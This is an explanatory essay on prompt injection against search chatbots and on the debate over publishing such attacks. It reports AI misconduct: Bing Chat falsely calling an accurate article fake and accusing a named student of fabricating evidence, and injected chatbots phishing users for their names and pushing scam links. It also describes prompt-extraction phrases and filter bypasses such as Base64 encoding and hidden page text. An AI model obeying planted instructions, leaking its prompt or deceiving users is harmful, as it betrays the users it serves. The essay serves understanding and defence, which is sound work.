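# Prompt injection against search chatbots and the debate over publishing the attacks

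## How search chatbots read web pages, and what it means to publish an attack

A search chatbot is a language model that retrieves web pages and uses them to answer questions. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode all work roughly this way. Prompt injection is text that makes a deployed model follow instructions its developer did not intend it to follow. With a search chatbot, that text can come from the user or from a web page the chatbot reads. Researchers have published prompt injection attacks since 2022, sometimes in enough detail for a stranger to repeat them, and they disagree about whether publishing protects users or helps attackers. Much of that disagreement depends on how the chatbots read a page and whether anyone can fix the weakness.

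### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a search chatbot the price of an adult ticket to the fictional Harwick Steam Museum. The developer has already supplied a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. The system prompt and the question come first in the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time.

The model first writes a search query, which seldom repeats the user's words exactly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, a help page for users, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about new cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider a short query on CCR8 immunotherapy, review the results, and then send a narrower query about one compound. If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory, the query can also include stored facts, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for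 restaurants gets a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Google's guide for website owners uses the term "query fan-out" for Google's version, in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. For the museum, one query would probably be enough.

A search index then returns a ranked list of pages. According to Google's guide, Google uses its ordinary ranking systems for AI answers too, and a page is eligible only if Google has indexed it and could show it with a snippet in normal search. An attacker must first get a page to rank, because a page that never ranks never reaches the model. This is much easier for a question about one small museum than for one about mortgages, because few pages compete to answer it.

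Next, software fetches the top few pages and reduces them to text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, describes how its Claude models search, select the most promising results, and retrieve their full content. An average page of 10 kilobytes comes to about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large page of documentation to about 25,000. Some systems pass on less. Perplexity extracts the relevant snippets and drops the rest, according to ByteByteGo's *How Perplexity Built an AI Google*, and a newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write a small program that filters the page before the text enters the context. This filtering saves tokens but may not improve security much, since a filter that keeps sentences about ticket prices will presumably keep false ones too.

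The surviving text is added to the context with the system prompt and the question, and the model writes its answer. Three average pages contribute about 7,500 tokens and the question perhaps fifteen, so strangers wrote nearly everything the model reads apart from the system prompt. If a chatbot searches in several rounds, as ChatGPT does, text from the first pages is already in the context when the model writes its next query.

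### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers label the parts of a modern chatbot's context with role tags, which mark where the system prompt ends, where the user's words begin, and which text came from a tool such as a web search. But the tags are tokens too. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about prompt injection, pointed out in November 2023 that OpenAI's programming interface accepts the parts as separate fields and then joins them into a single stream, with special tokens in between.

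Training is supposed to teach models how much authority each role tag carries. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the system prompt should outrank the user, and the model should use retrieved text as information but never follow instructions in it. To test whether models keep to this order internally, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to identify the tag. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only how the tag itself affected the activations.

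They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as "reasoning" with the correct tags and 83 percent with no tags. When the experimenters wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which label text as coming from the user, the reasoning passages still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. The model's internal representation of the text depended on the wording, and the tags made almost no difference.

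Ye and colleagues also tested 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent (a model that can act through tools) leak private data. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe showed the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it showed the most. That is a correlation, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause. They took injected passages written in the style of a model's own reasoning and had another model paraphrase them, keeping the argument but removing the style. The success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. Probes need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the large search chatbots do not provide, so applying the probe results to those products is an inference. It seems reasonable because those products use the same kind of tags.

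Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. Suppose the museum's website has a search box for its catalogue, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the search term early, and the database will run the rest as a command. In both attacks, a developer has joined trusted text to untrusted text, and the receiving system acts on the result. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), places prompt injection in the same family of weaknesses as SQL injection, though the standard catalogue of software weaknesses also has a separate entry for prompt injection.

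A developer can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's words separately to fill the blank. The database identifies the command before it fills the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such separation between commands and data, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to some passages, or mark retrieved text as data. Either may lower the odds of a successful attack, but neither creates that separation. Blocking known phrases helps even less, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

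Search chatbots pose a further difficulty of their own because web pages are supposed to influence their answers. If a museum's page asks visitors to book by telephone before noon, that is grammatically an instruction, and a good chatbot should pass it on. It differs from an attack in whom it addresses and whose purpose it serves, which depend on the meaning of the text and can't be determined from punctuation.

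David C prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy": a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused one can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a wrong answer. If it can also call tools, he advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to those tools.

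### Words that only the chatbot reads

In the museum example, the page shows human readers an adult price of £12. Someone who can edit the page adds a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling AI models to state the price as £4. That sentence is an injected instruction, and the page is now a planted page. A visitor with a browser sees £12, while the chatbot receives both the price and the instruction and may report either figure. If it reports £4 and cites the page, a user who follows the link will find £12 and no visible source for the £4.

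The trick works because a web page consists of text and separate rules for displaying it. The rules set colours and sizes, and can hide a block of text. A browser applies these rules, but a text extractor typically ignores them and collects the words.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put this to a small test. He published a fake council page about garden-bin collections that gave the annual subscription as £52, and placed six instructions in it for any AI model that read the page. One asked the model to state that the subscription was free. The others asked for more alarming things, such as running a command or emailing his configuration files to an outside address. He used a different hiding place for each:

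| Where the instruction sat | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|
| A comment in the page's code | No |
| The written description attached to an image | No |
| A block that the styling rules keep off the screen | Yes |
| White text on a white background | Yes |
| An element one pixel in size | Yes |
| A visible note addressed to AI assistants | Yes |

The extractor kept everything that the page's code stored as ordinary text, so it dropped the comment and the image description. Four instructions remained in the extracted text, including the one to call the subscription free, which appeared a few lines below the true price.

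It had no effect. Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them through an agent that could write files and send email, and each time the answer gave the correct £52. Each time the system also listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and he later found no new files, tasks or sent mail. The test covered one page on one home system, and five of the six instructions asked for things that would look suspicious to almost anybody, so it is better evidence about extraction than about resistance. Saxton notes that the next page will have different wording, so he does not rely on the result and blocks any agent that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run.

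Extraction can also lose content that people see. For example, Anthropic's tool does not support pages that build their content with JavaScript. Google mentions in its guide that some newer agents work from screenshots, where white-on-white text should be as invisible to the agent as it is to a person. What a chatbot reads therefore depends on its pipeline, and an attack that works on one product may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the model.

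### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The museum attack is an indirect injection, in which the attacker puts the instruction in content that the chatbot reads for somebody else. The attacker needs no account with the chatbot, and the victim is a user who did nothing unusual. David C gives a workplace example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and an applicant hides a line in his CV asking for approval.

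In a direct injection, users type the text themselves. A typical aim is to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. Any harm then falls on the developer and is often slight.

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. People often confuse this with prompt injection. In December 2023, Willison complained that a guide to responsible use from Meta mentioned prompt injection only once and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is jailbreaking. Willison (2024) is a post about the distinction. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection works by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, while jailbreaking attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the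 model. An attack that doesn't join the two kinds of text is not prompt injection. He chose the name because SQL injection also depends on joining trusted and untrusted strings.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. When a user types text that imitates a system prompt to get forbidden content, Ye and colleagues count it as both, because the user is claiming the authority of a higher role. Experts have also argued over individual cases. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an exchange in which Riley Goodside presented an attack that used invisible text and another well-known prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection.

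Asking who could get hurt is useful when deciding whether to publish an attack. A published jailbreak mostly helps people misuse a model they already have access to, while a published indirect injection helps them deceive or rob somebody else's users.

### The choices open to a finder

The debate over publishing attacks uses terms from computer security that long predate chatbots. The vendor is the company that makes or runs the product. A patch is a change to the product that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody other than the vendor knows about, or is already exploiting, before a patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to prepare.

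Someone who finds an attack has four options. Under full disclosure, they publish everything without waiting for the vendor, so users, rival researchers and criminals all learn of the danger at once. Under coordinated disclosure, they report the flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. Withholding means publishing the finding without the prompts, code or details needed to repeat it. Finally, they can stay silent, which gives attackers nothing but leaves users exposed to anyone who makes the same discovery. That risk is worth considering with prompt injection, because the attack may be just a well-chosen sentence.

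A case can start as coordinated disclosure and end as full disclosure. Willison followed one such case in late 2023 involving Writer, a company that sells a writing assistant to businesses. The researcher Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor found that a web page with hidden text could make the assistant leak passages from a user's private documents. They reported this to Writer on 29 November, with an explanation and a video. On 5 December Writer replied that it did not consider the matter a security issue. By 15 December the attack was public, including the hidden instruction, and three days later the leak appeared to be closed.

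Withholding the text of an attack may not hide how it works. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT use the plugins it had at the time to fetch a user's latest email and send its contents to an outside address. He published a screenshot but not the injected text. Willison observed that ChatGPT's replies in the screenshot gave a good indication of what had happened.

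The worry about publishing attacks is that they are what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom separates cases where the danger lies in specific data, such as a blueprint, from cases where the general idea is enough. Rehberger could hold back the data, but the idea that a web page can contain instructions that a chatbot follows was already public, and a competent person who has the idea can often work out some wording by trial and error.

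Coordinated disclosure depends heavily on a patch. The finder keeps quiet for a while, which leaves users unknowingly exposed, and the vendor uses the time to remove the flaw. By the day of publication, the attack no longer works on an updated product, and everyone can study it fairly safely. Without a patch, this arrangement seems to make less sense, because the delay has no natural end and the attack may work as well on the day of publication as it did on the day of the report. It is also unclear who should receive the report when every vendor's models have the same weakness. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries deal with SQL injection.

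Vendors can still fix parts of these attacks. Many injection attacks need a way to send stolen data out, and that route is often ordinary software. In April 2023 Roman Samoilenko showed that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image from an attacker's server, with pieces of the conversation included in the image's address. In December OpenAI began checking image addresses before displaying the images. Willison called the fix half-baked because it did not yet cover the iPhone app and a clever attacker could probably get around it. The check was a conventional patch for a flaw that a vendor could locate and close, but it did not stop injected instructions from reaching the model.

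## First disclosures: GPT-3 in 2022 and Bing Chat's hidden instructions in 2023

The earliest known report of prompt injection was private. In early May 2022, staff at Preamble, an AI security company based in Pittsburgh, were testing GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to software developers. They found that a single line from a user could override the instructions above it. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh describes one of the first tests. The prompt listed sample sentences with TRUE or FALSE answers and ended with an instruction to disregard its instructions and mark a sentence about a banana as FALSE, which GPT-3 did.

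Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and Preamble sent more examples the next day. On 19 May Preamble suggested ways to reduce the risk, mainly by marking each token as trusted or untrusted so that the model would follow commands only from trusted tokens. David C later argued that language models lack this separation between commands and data.

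McHugh writes that the attack was so simple and effective that the company decided not to publish its methods. The company also applied for patents on its defences, so caution may not have been its only reason to wait. It published its account of the report on 22 September 2022, when the flaw was already in the news, "in the interest of establishing an accurate historical record".

Preamble's own staff had described the attack in public before that. On 5 September, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) released a preprint, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. Preamble paid for the work and employed seven of the eight authors. The paper included a fill-in-the-blank template for the attack and mentioned a report to OpenAI. It partly contradicts the usual account, given in Selvi's (2022) *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* for the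 security firm NCC Group, that the flaw stayed private until Riley Goodside posted about it on Twitter a week later. The preprint also supports part of Preamble's story by establishing that the company's staff knew of the attack before Goodside's post, though the May date still depends on the company's own copies of its emails.

The preprint offers little evidence about GPT-3. Its one screenshot shows the model rating the attacker's label as more likely than the correct one by nearly 14 percentage points. Branch and colleagues then tried 40 prompts on three models of an older type. The attack changed the answer 42.5 percent of the time for BERT and 67.5 percent for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. But these models fill in a missing word and are not trained to follow instructions, so they may only have picked a nearby word from the text.

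### Goodside, Willison and a week of failed defences

Goodside, a data scientist, posted his examples on or just before 12 September 2022. He had asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to drop the task and output a mocking phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase. In another version, he warned GPT-3 in the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that it must keep translating, but it still output the phrase.

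On 12 September, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and warned that any user of software built on GPT-3 could try Goodside's attack. He also showed that the attack could expose the prompt itself. He asked GPT-3 for a copy of the translation prompt it had been given, and it printed the prompt, then translated his attack into Spanish as the prompt had instructed.

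Several proposed defences failed within days. Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside quotation marks in a strict data format. Brian Mastenbrook got past this with text that appeared to finish the quoted passage and begin a new task. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks, but Marco Buono wrote an injection with an extra sentence addressed to the detector, and the detector reported no injection. Willison hoped for something like a parameterised query, with one field for the developer's instructions and another for the user's text. Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted separate fields, and attacks in the user's field still worked.

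Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that separate fields looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

The publicity also reached people who wanted to cause trouble. On 15 September Remoteli.io, a recruitment startup, released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users made it print nonsense and reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. Willison preserved his favourite result, in which the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The attacks were worded much like Goodside's, so his posts probably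 helped users write them. But Willison had publicly explained the danger three days before the startup released its bot.

### Measuring the flaw, and whether OpenAI fixed it

Goodside and Willison had shown with a handful of screenshots that the attack could work, but not how often. In November, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published the first substantial figures in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, such as one for correcting grammar, and attacked each by inserting text where a user's words would go. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker tries to make it print the developer's prompt.

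Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6 percent of the time against text-davinci-002, the strongest GPT-3 model tested, when the chosen phrase was hateful. With a harmless phrase, the rate rose to 70 percent. Adding a row of ten characters to separate the attack from the text before it raised the rate from 43.6 percent to 58.6 percent.

Prompt leaking was harder. A direct request to print the prompt worked 2.9 percent of the time, while asking the model to check the prompt's spelling worked 23.6 percent of the time. Presumably the model was more likely to repeat the text as part of an ordinary editing task. A developer who tested only the direct request would have underestimated the risk.

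The figures for different models were less intuitive:

| GPT-3 model | Successful goal hijacking |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 13.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

The table lists the models roughly from least to most capable, and the most capable was the easiest to hijack. In his retrospective, McHugh explains that early GPT-3 models only continued a text, so there was little to override. In January 2022 OpenAI released versions trained to follow instructions and warned that they might be easier to misuse. A model that is better at following a developer's instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. The table fits that idea only loosely, because babbage was easier to hijack than the larger curie, and Perez and Ribeiro did not test the cause.

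Perez and Ribeiro also released the code that assembled the attacks, so anyone could repeat the measurements or use the same method on a live product. They concluded that even attackers with little skill could exploit GPT-3, so publishing the code did less to make attacks possible than to make it easy to try many variations quickly.

Six months after Preamble first emailed OpenAI about text-davinci-002, Perez and Ribeiro reported that the same model followed a simple attack more than half the time. Preamble's timeline lists no fix, and McHugh doesn't mention one in his retrospective. OpenAI may have used the report in work on later models, which outsiders could not have seen. But Preamble's four months of silence produced no visible protection for people using GPT-3.

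A few more months would probably not have helped. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes a 2022 attempt to protect GPT-3 and similar models by fine-tuning, which here meant training the finished models further on examples of attacks. The study found that this defence had limits. It also found that large GPT-3 models were more vulnerable than the smaller, older GPT-2, which matches the pattern Perez and Ribeiro saw.

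### Bing Chat's instructions

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It included Bing Chat, a search chatbot that Microsoft first opened to a limited group of testers. Prompt injection was well known among enthusiasts by then. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* mentions that the blogger Shawn Wang had already used it to expose the prompts behind an assistant in Notion, a program for notes and documents.

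Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, tried prompt injection on Bing Chat a day after testers got access, and he posted the results on Twitter on 9 February. He told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and asked what was at the beginning of the document. As Neowin's *The new Bing chatbot is tricked into revealing its code name Sydney* (2023) recounts, Bing Chat replied that it could not disregard them, but then quoted the opening line, which gave its code name, Sydney. Liu asked for the following sentences, five at a time, and collected a list of rules. They covered how Bing Chat should introduce itself, which language it should use, and how to avoid controversy and copyright infringement, and they forbade it to disclose the name Sydney.

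Liu's message worked because the model processed the system prompt and the conversation as a single document, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* explains. Liu's later request to reveal the prompt could therefore override the rule to keep it secret. Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving the rules out, because a model can follow a system prompt only if the prompt is in its context, where the model can also copy it.

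There was some reason to doubt the list, because a language model can invent a plausible set of rules as easily as it can repeat a real one. Marvin von Hagen, a student at another university, provided a check. He told Bing Chat he was an OpenAI developer who wanted to improve its performance, and ordered it to print the full Sydney document. Bing Chat replied that it could not print, then displayed the text in the chat window. According to Jeffrey in *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*, the text matched Liu's list word for word.

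The match makes it unlikely that Bing Chat invented the rules, because a model making them up would probably have produced different ones in a different conversation. The evidence is slightly weaker than it would be for a chatbot without web access, since Bing Chat could search the web, where Liu's findings had already been published. The match also does not show that the list was complete.

### What Microsoft changed

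By Friday 10 February, Liu's original prompt had stopped working. Liu told Ars Technica that he would be very surprised if Microsoft had done more than "a slight content filter tweak". He suspected that people could still get around it, since they were still jailbreaking ChatGPT months after its release.

He then tested his prediction in a new attempt. He told Bing Chat that a developer mode was active, cited several facts he already knew about Sydney, and asked for a self-test in which it would recite its first five rules. Bing Chat recited them, and Jeffrey notes that it also confirmed it was in developer mode.

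Microsoft blocked Liu's first wording in about a day, but Liu soon found another that leaked the instructions again, which shows that Microsoft's change was narrow. Liu guessed that it was a content filter. A filter that looked for Liu's phrases would explain both results, but so would a new line in the system prompt or a little extra training.

### Bing Chat and the reports about it

GPT-3 could not look anything up in 2022, so nothing that Goodside or Willison published could affect its answers until OpenAI trained a new model on it. When a user asked Bing Chat about Liu's findings, however, the chatbot could retrieve a news article about its own flaw and add it to its context.

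On 14 February Ars Technica described how Bing Chat responded to the site's earlier article. In several conversations Bing Chat called the article false and its publisher biased. It named Liu as the source of a false report, claimed that he had fabricated his screenshots, and accused him of trying to attack it. Von Hagen repeated the experiment at the site's request and got similar, though not identical, replies. Liu said that he did not take the chatbot's opinion of him very seriously, but he found it interesting that it chose to call the article fake rather than admit its own wrongdoing.

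The episode itself soon attracted attention. Willison's later timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a 15 February tweet from Gareth Corfield, who was starting to worry about the "virtual safety" of Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter. Willison published his own post that day, with a threat from Bing Chat as its title: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first."

The transcripts show that Bing Chat more than once produced hostile replies about an accurate article and a named person, but any account of the cause is inference. One explanation is that the article supplied Liu's name and the accusation, and the model continued the conversation as a character who had just been accused of something. This is simpler than supposing that the chatbot recognised Liu and resented him.

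The system prompt may have contributed to the denial. If Liu's list was genuine, Bing Chat had both the name Sydney and a rule against disclosing it in its context when it denied the article. The denial was untrue but consistent with that rule, which Bing Chat would have broken by confirming the report. Nobody outside Microsoft could test this explanation, because that would have required removing the rule and asking again.

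Whatever their cause, the denials were worthless as evidence about Liu's finding, but they could mislead a user who asked the search engine whether the rumour was true. The article only described an attack, but a malicious author could write a page that contained one, which would be an indirect injection.

### What each disclosure cost and gained

Preamble's silence kept the method from potential abusers for four months, but the benefit was probably small. By Preamble's own account, the models of 2022 had no connection to outside networks or company databases, and the worst an attacker could usually do was make a model produce forbidden text or a wrong label. Meanwhile, developers kept building products that pasted users' text into prompts, with no public warning that this was unsafe. The attack was also easy to find, so silence could not have kept it secret for long. Unless Goodside had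 read the preprint, he discovered it independently about four months after Preamble did. Preamble also lost some of the credit. McHugh had called the flaw "command injection" in a patent application, but people use Willison's term, "prompt injection".

Goodside's posts embarrassed one startup and showed many people a new way to disrupt a chatbot. They also started a public search for defences. Four of these quickly failed, which was useful to know for any developer who might otherwise have relied on one. Preamble and OpenAI could have learned the same things in a private exchange, but only the two companies would have known.

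Liu's disclosure made Microsoft's rules public, but most of them concerned manners, and there is no sign that any user lost data. The leak was of some use to later attackers. Perez and Ribeiro had warned that a leaked prompt could help someone design a better attack, and Liu used details from the first leak to make his second attempt more convincing. Von Hagen's request also included the name Sydney, which Liu had just made public.

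Microsoft reacted to Liu in about a day, while OpenAI had shown no visible reaction to Preamble in four months. Publicity may partly explain the difference, but the vendors, the products and the potential embarrassment were different too. Microsoft also had an easier task, because it blocked a phrase and left the weakness in place. Users learned how ineffective the block was only because Liu kept trying in public. As a result, for at least part of that February, anyone who asked Bing Chat about his discovery might have read that he had faked it.

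## Bing Chat and instructions hidden in web pages, 2023

A web page triggered Bing Chat's hostile replies about Liu, though nobody had written it for that purpose. In *More than you've asked for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) mention a similar case, in which Bing Chat turned hostile towards a user after reading a criticism of it that the user had posted. They regard this as an accidental indirect injection, and ask what an attacker could achieve by writing such a page on purpose.

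In mid-February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of sequire technology, an IT company in Saarbrücken, took the idea to CISPA, a German research centre for information security. The joint team ran its first experiments and wrote them up within days, according to Koltermann (2023) in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*. The paper appeared on 23 February. The team could not yet use Bing Chat because Microsoft had not made it available to them in Germany, co-author Sahar Abdelnabi explained in The CyberWire's podcast episode *A dark side to LLMs* (2023). They instead tested imitations of the products they expected companies to release.

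Once Greshake, Endres and colleagues had access to Bing Chat, they repeated most of the attacks on the live chatbot. They reported the results in May 2023 in a revision of their paper, retitled *Not what you've signed up for*, which describes attacks on Bing Chat, the code-writing assistant GitHub Copilot and their own imitations.

### An attack on somebody else's conversation

Goodside and Liu had attacked their own conversations. Indirect injection lets an attacker target somebody else's conversation just by putting text where the chatbot will read it. Greshake told Vice, in *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, that a comment on somebody else's website could be enough.

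The attack also takes little skill, because the attacker only has to write a paragraph of English. Earlier attacks on machine-learning models often relied on optimisation algorithms or on control over part of the model.

The essayist Gwern Branwen had anticipated part of this before the paper appeared, comparing a model that retrieves web pages to a computer that downloads strangers' code and runs it with full privileges. Greshake quotes the comparison with approval in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay of 21 March. The paper mainly added a systematic list of what an attacker could do and a set of demonstrations.

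Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver an injected instruction. An attacker can put it on a web page and wait for a model to read it, email it to a model that processes incoming messages, or trick users into pasting it into a chatbot, for instance by adding it to text that users copy from a website. The web page is the obvious choice for attacking a search chatbot, and in early 2023 Bing Chat could read one in two ways.

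### Search results and the browser sidebar

The first way was ordinary search, which added text from the top results to the context, according to Microsoft's product description *The new Bing* (April 2023). An attacker would have the separate problem of getting a planted page into those results.

The second way was through a sidebar in Edge, Microsoft's browser. If the user had switched the feature on, Bing Chat could read the page open in the browser and answer questions about it. The attacker's page did not have to rank in any search, but the victim had to visit it and start a conversation in the sidebar. According to Greshake's demonstration website, the user did not have to mention the page.

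Greshake writes in his essay that an injected instruction stayed active while the user moved to other sites and tabs, until the user reset the chat on a clean page. Closing the original page did not remove its text from the chatbot's context.

Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat only through the Edge sidebar. They wrote instructions into HTML files on their own computers, opened the files in Edge and talked to the chatbot. To test the search route, they would have had to publish a planted page and let Bing index it, and other people might then have retrieved it. The results therefore show what the model did after reading an instruction. The team believes that the search route would work too, and mentions people who had put instructions for Bing on their personal pages and seen some effect. That seems likely, since the same model read both kinds of text, but Microsoft could have shortened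 or filtered search results in ways it did not apply to text from the sidebar.

In the paper's experiments, the instructions were in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't display. Bing's sidebar evidently passed such comments on, whereas Saxton's extractor, three years later, dropped them. The public demonstration used ordinary text in a font of size zero.

Text in a web page could also get past Bing's filters. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a well-known jailbreak, but not if the same sort of text was in a web page. Greshake inferred that an outer moderation layer checked what users typed and what Bing Chat wrote, but not what it read. He found that a page could change the model's behaviour just by imitating the role labels that mark a system message. Bing blocked such labels in users' messages, but he got around this by encoding the whole text in Base64, a standard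 way of writing data as letters and digits, and asking Bing Chat to decode it silently.

### What Bing Chat did for the attacker

In the session that the revised paper quotes at greatest length, one of the researchers played a user who asked about the next day's weather. The open page contained instructions for the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat gave the forecast and then asked whether the user had any plans. The user mentioned work, then journalism. Bing Chat asked about topics and whether the user wrote under a pen name. After the user shared an article and a name, Bing Chat offered a link to an exclusive online community, with an access code made from the name.

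The code was the user's name, spelled roughly backwards, and it was part of the link's address, so following the link would have sent the name to the attacker. When the user asked what the link was, Bing Chat described career benefits and assured the user they would not regret it.

Greshake and colleagues emphasise that the page did not tell the model which topics or methods of persuasion to use. Their published prompt does explain how to put the name in a link and disguise the link, so the model contributed the conversation leading up to it. This was an advance on the GPT-3 models they had tried the same attack on in February, which often failed to ask for the name or pass it on. The team had to make those models copy the attacker's command into their replies so that it would still be there in the next turn. Abdelnabi told The CyberWire that the attacks worked much better on better models.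 Perez and Ribeiro had found a similar but rough pattern among the GPT-3 models.

Other pages were designed to make money for the attacker. One instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to log in through a link to claim it. Bing Chat added, unprompted, that the offer was valid for a limited time. When a page instructed it only to get the user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent security update for Edge. A less conspicuous version instructed it to add the attacker's link to its answers whenever possible. One answer listed two genuine search results and then the attacker's link, in the same format. This version was probably more dangerous because users would see nothing unusual.

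Another group of pages interfered with the chatbot's answers, which matters most for a search engine. One page contained an instruction for Bing Chat to use nothing from *The New York Times*. The chatbot still showed the newspaper among its links when asked for the day's American headlines, but left it out of the summary. When asked about the newspaper directly, it replied that the *Times* was known for misinformation. When asked for evidence, it ran new searches and summarised a Wikipedia article on controversies about the newspaper, along with corrections the *Times* had published. In one session it claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited a real but irrelevant report that Twitter had removed its verification badge.

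A user who checked those citations would have found real articles. The instruction had affected which searches the model ran and how it described the results, so the usual advice to follow the links would have helped only a reader who compared each article with Bing Chat's summary.

The team got similar results with a page that told Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The chatbot did so and misdescribed an article it had found. Without the planted page, it summarised the same article correctly. Greshake and colleagues point out that the injected instruction may not have been the only cause, because the model's earlier false answers were also in the context by then.

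To bias Bing Chat's answers, the researchers adapted a method from studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to repeat a user's opinions. The web page contained a short biography of a conservative or a liberal person and asked for answers that such a person would agree with, without naming any issues. Bing Chat's answers leaned the same way on various political topics, often throughout the session. The researchers also used a page to make the chatbot advertise something without marking it as an advertisement.

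The last group of pages made Bing Chat less useful. One told it to do a long task before every reply, and Bing Chat often timed out. Another told it to replace the letters in its search queries with lookalike characters. The queries looked normal but returned irrelevant results, and Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer and cited those results.

### Attacks on imitation products

Some attacks needed abilities that Bing Chat did not have or that the team could not test safely. The team built a chat program for these around an OpenAI model and told the model it could use tools such as a search function, a mailbox and a memory. The tools returned text the team had prepared, without sending any mail or contacting real websites.

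In one test, the program read an email with instructions to send the same email to everyone in the user's address book. It did so, then reported that it had followed the instructions. In principle, each recipient's assistant could have done the same, spreading the message like a computer worm. In another test, the program saved an injected instruction in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about their last conversation. It then read the memory and began following the instruction again.

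The team also tested how small an injection could be. They hid one short sentence in a copy of Wikipedia's article on Einstein, instructing the model to search for a certain keyword. That search returned a second page with the full attack, which made the model talk like a pirate. The first instruction took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context, less than 2 percent. An attacker who can add only a line to a popular page could use this method to feed the model as much text as they like.

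GitHub Copilot was a live product, but the results against it were weaker. The team hid instructions in the comments of a software package, and Copilot could pick them up when a programmer used the package. The attack depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

### How much the demonstrations prove

The paper contains no success rates. Greshake and colleagues explain that a rate would depend on the user's first question, how the conversation developed and whether the user believed the chatbot, and they left such measurements to later work. That explanation is fair for the full attack, but they could have opened the same page in a hundred fresh conversations and recorded how often Bing Chat asked for a name. Without such a count, a reader can't tell whether the attack worked nine times in ten or once in three.

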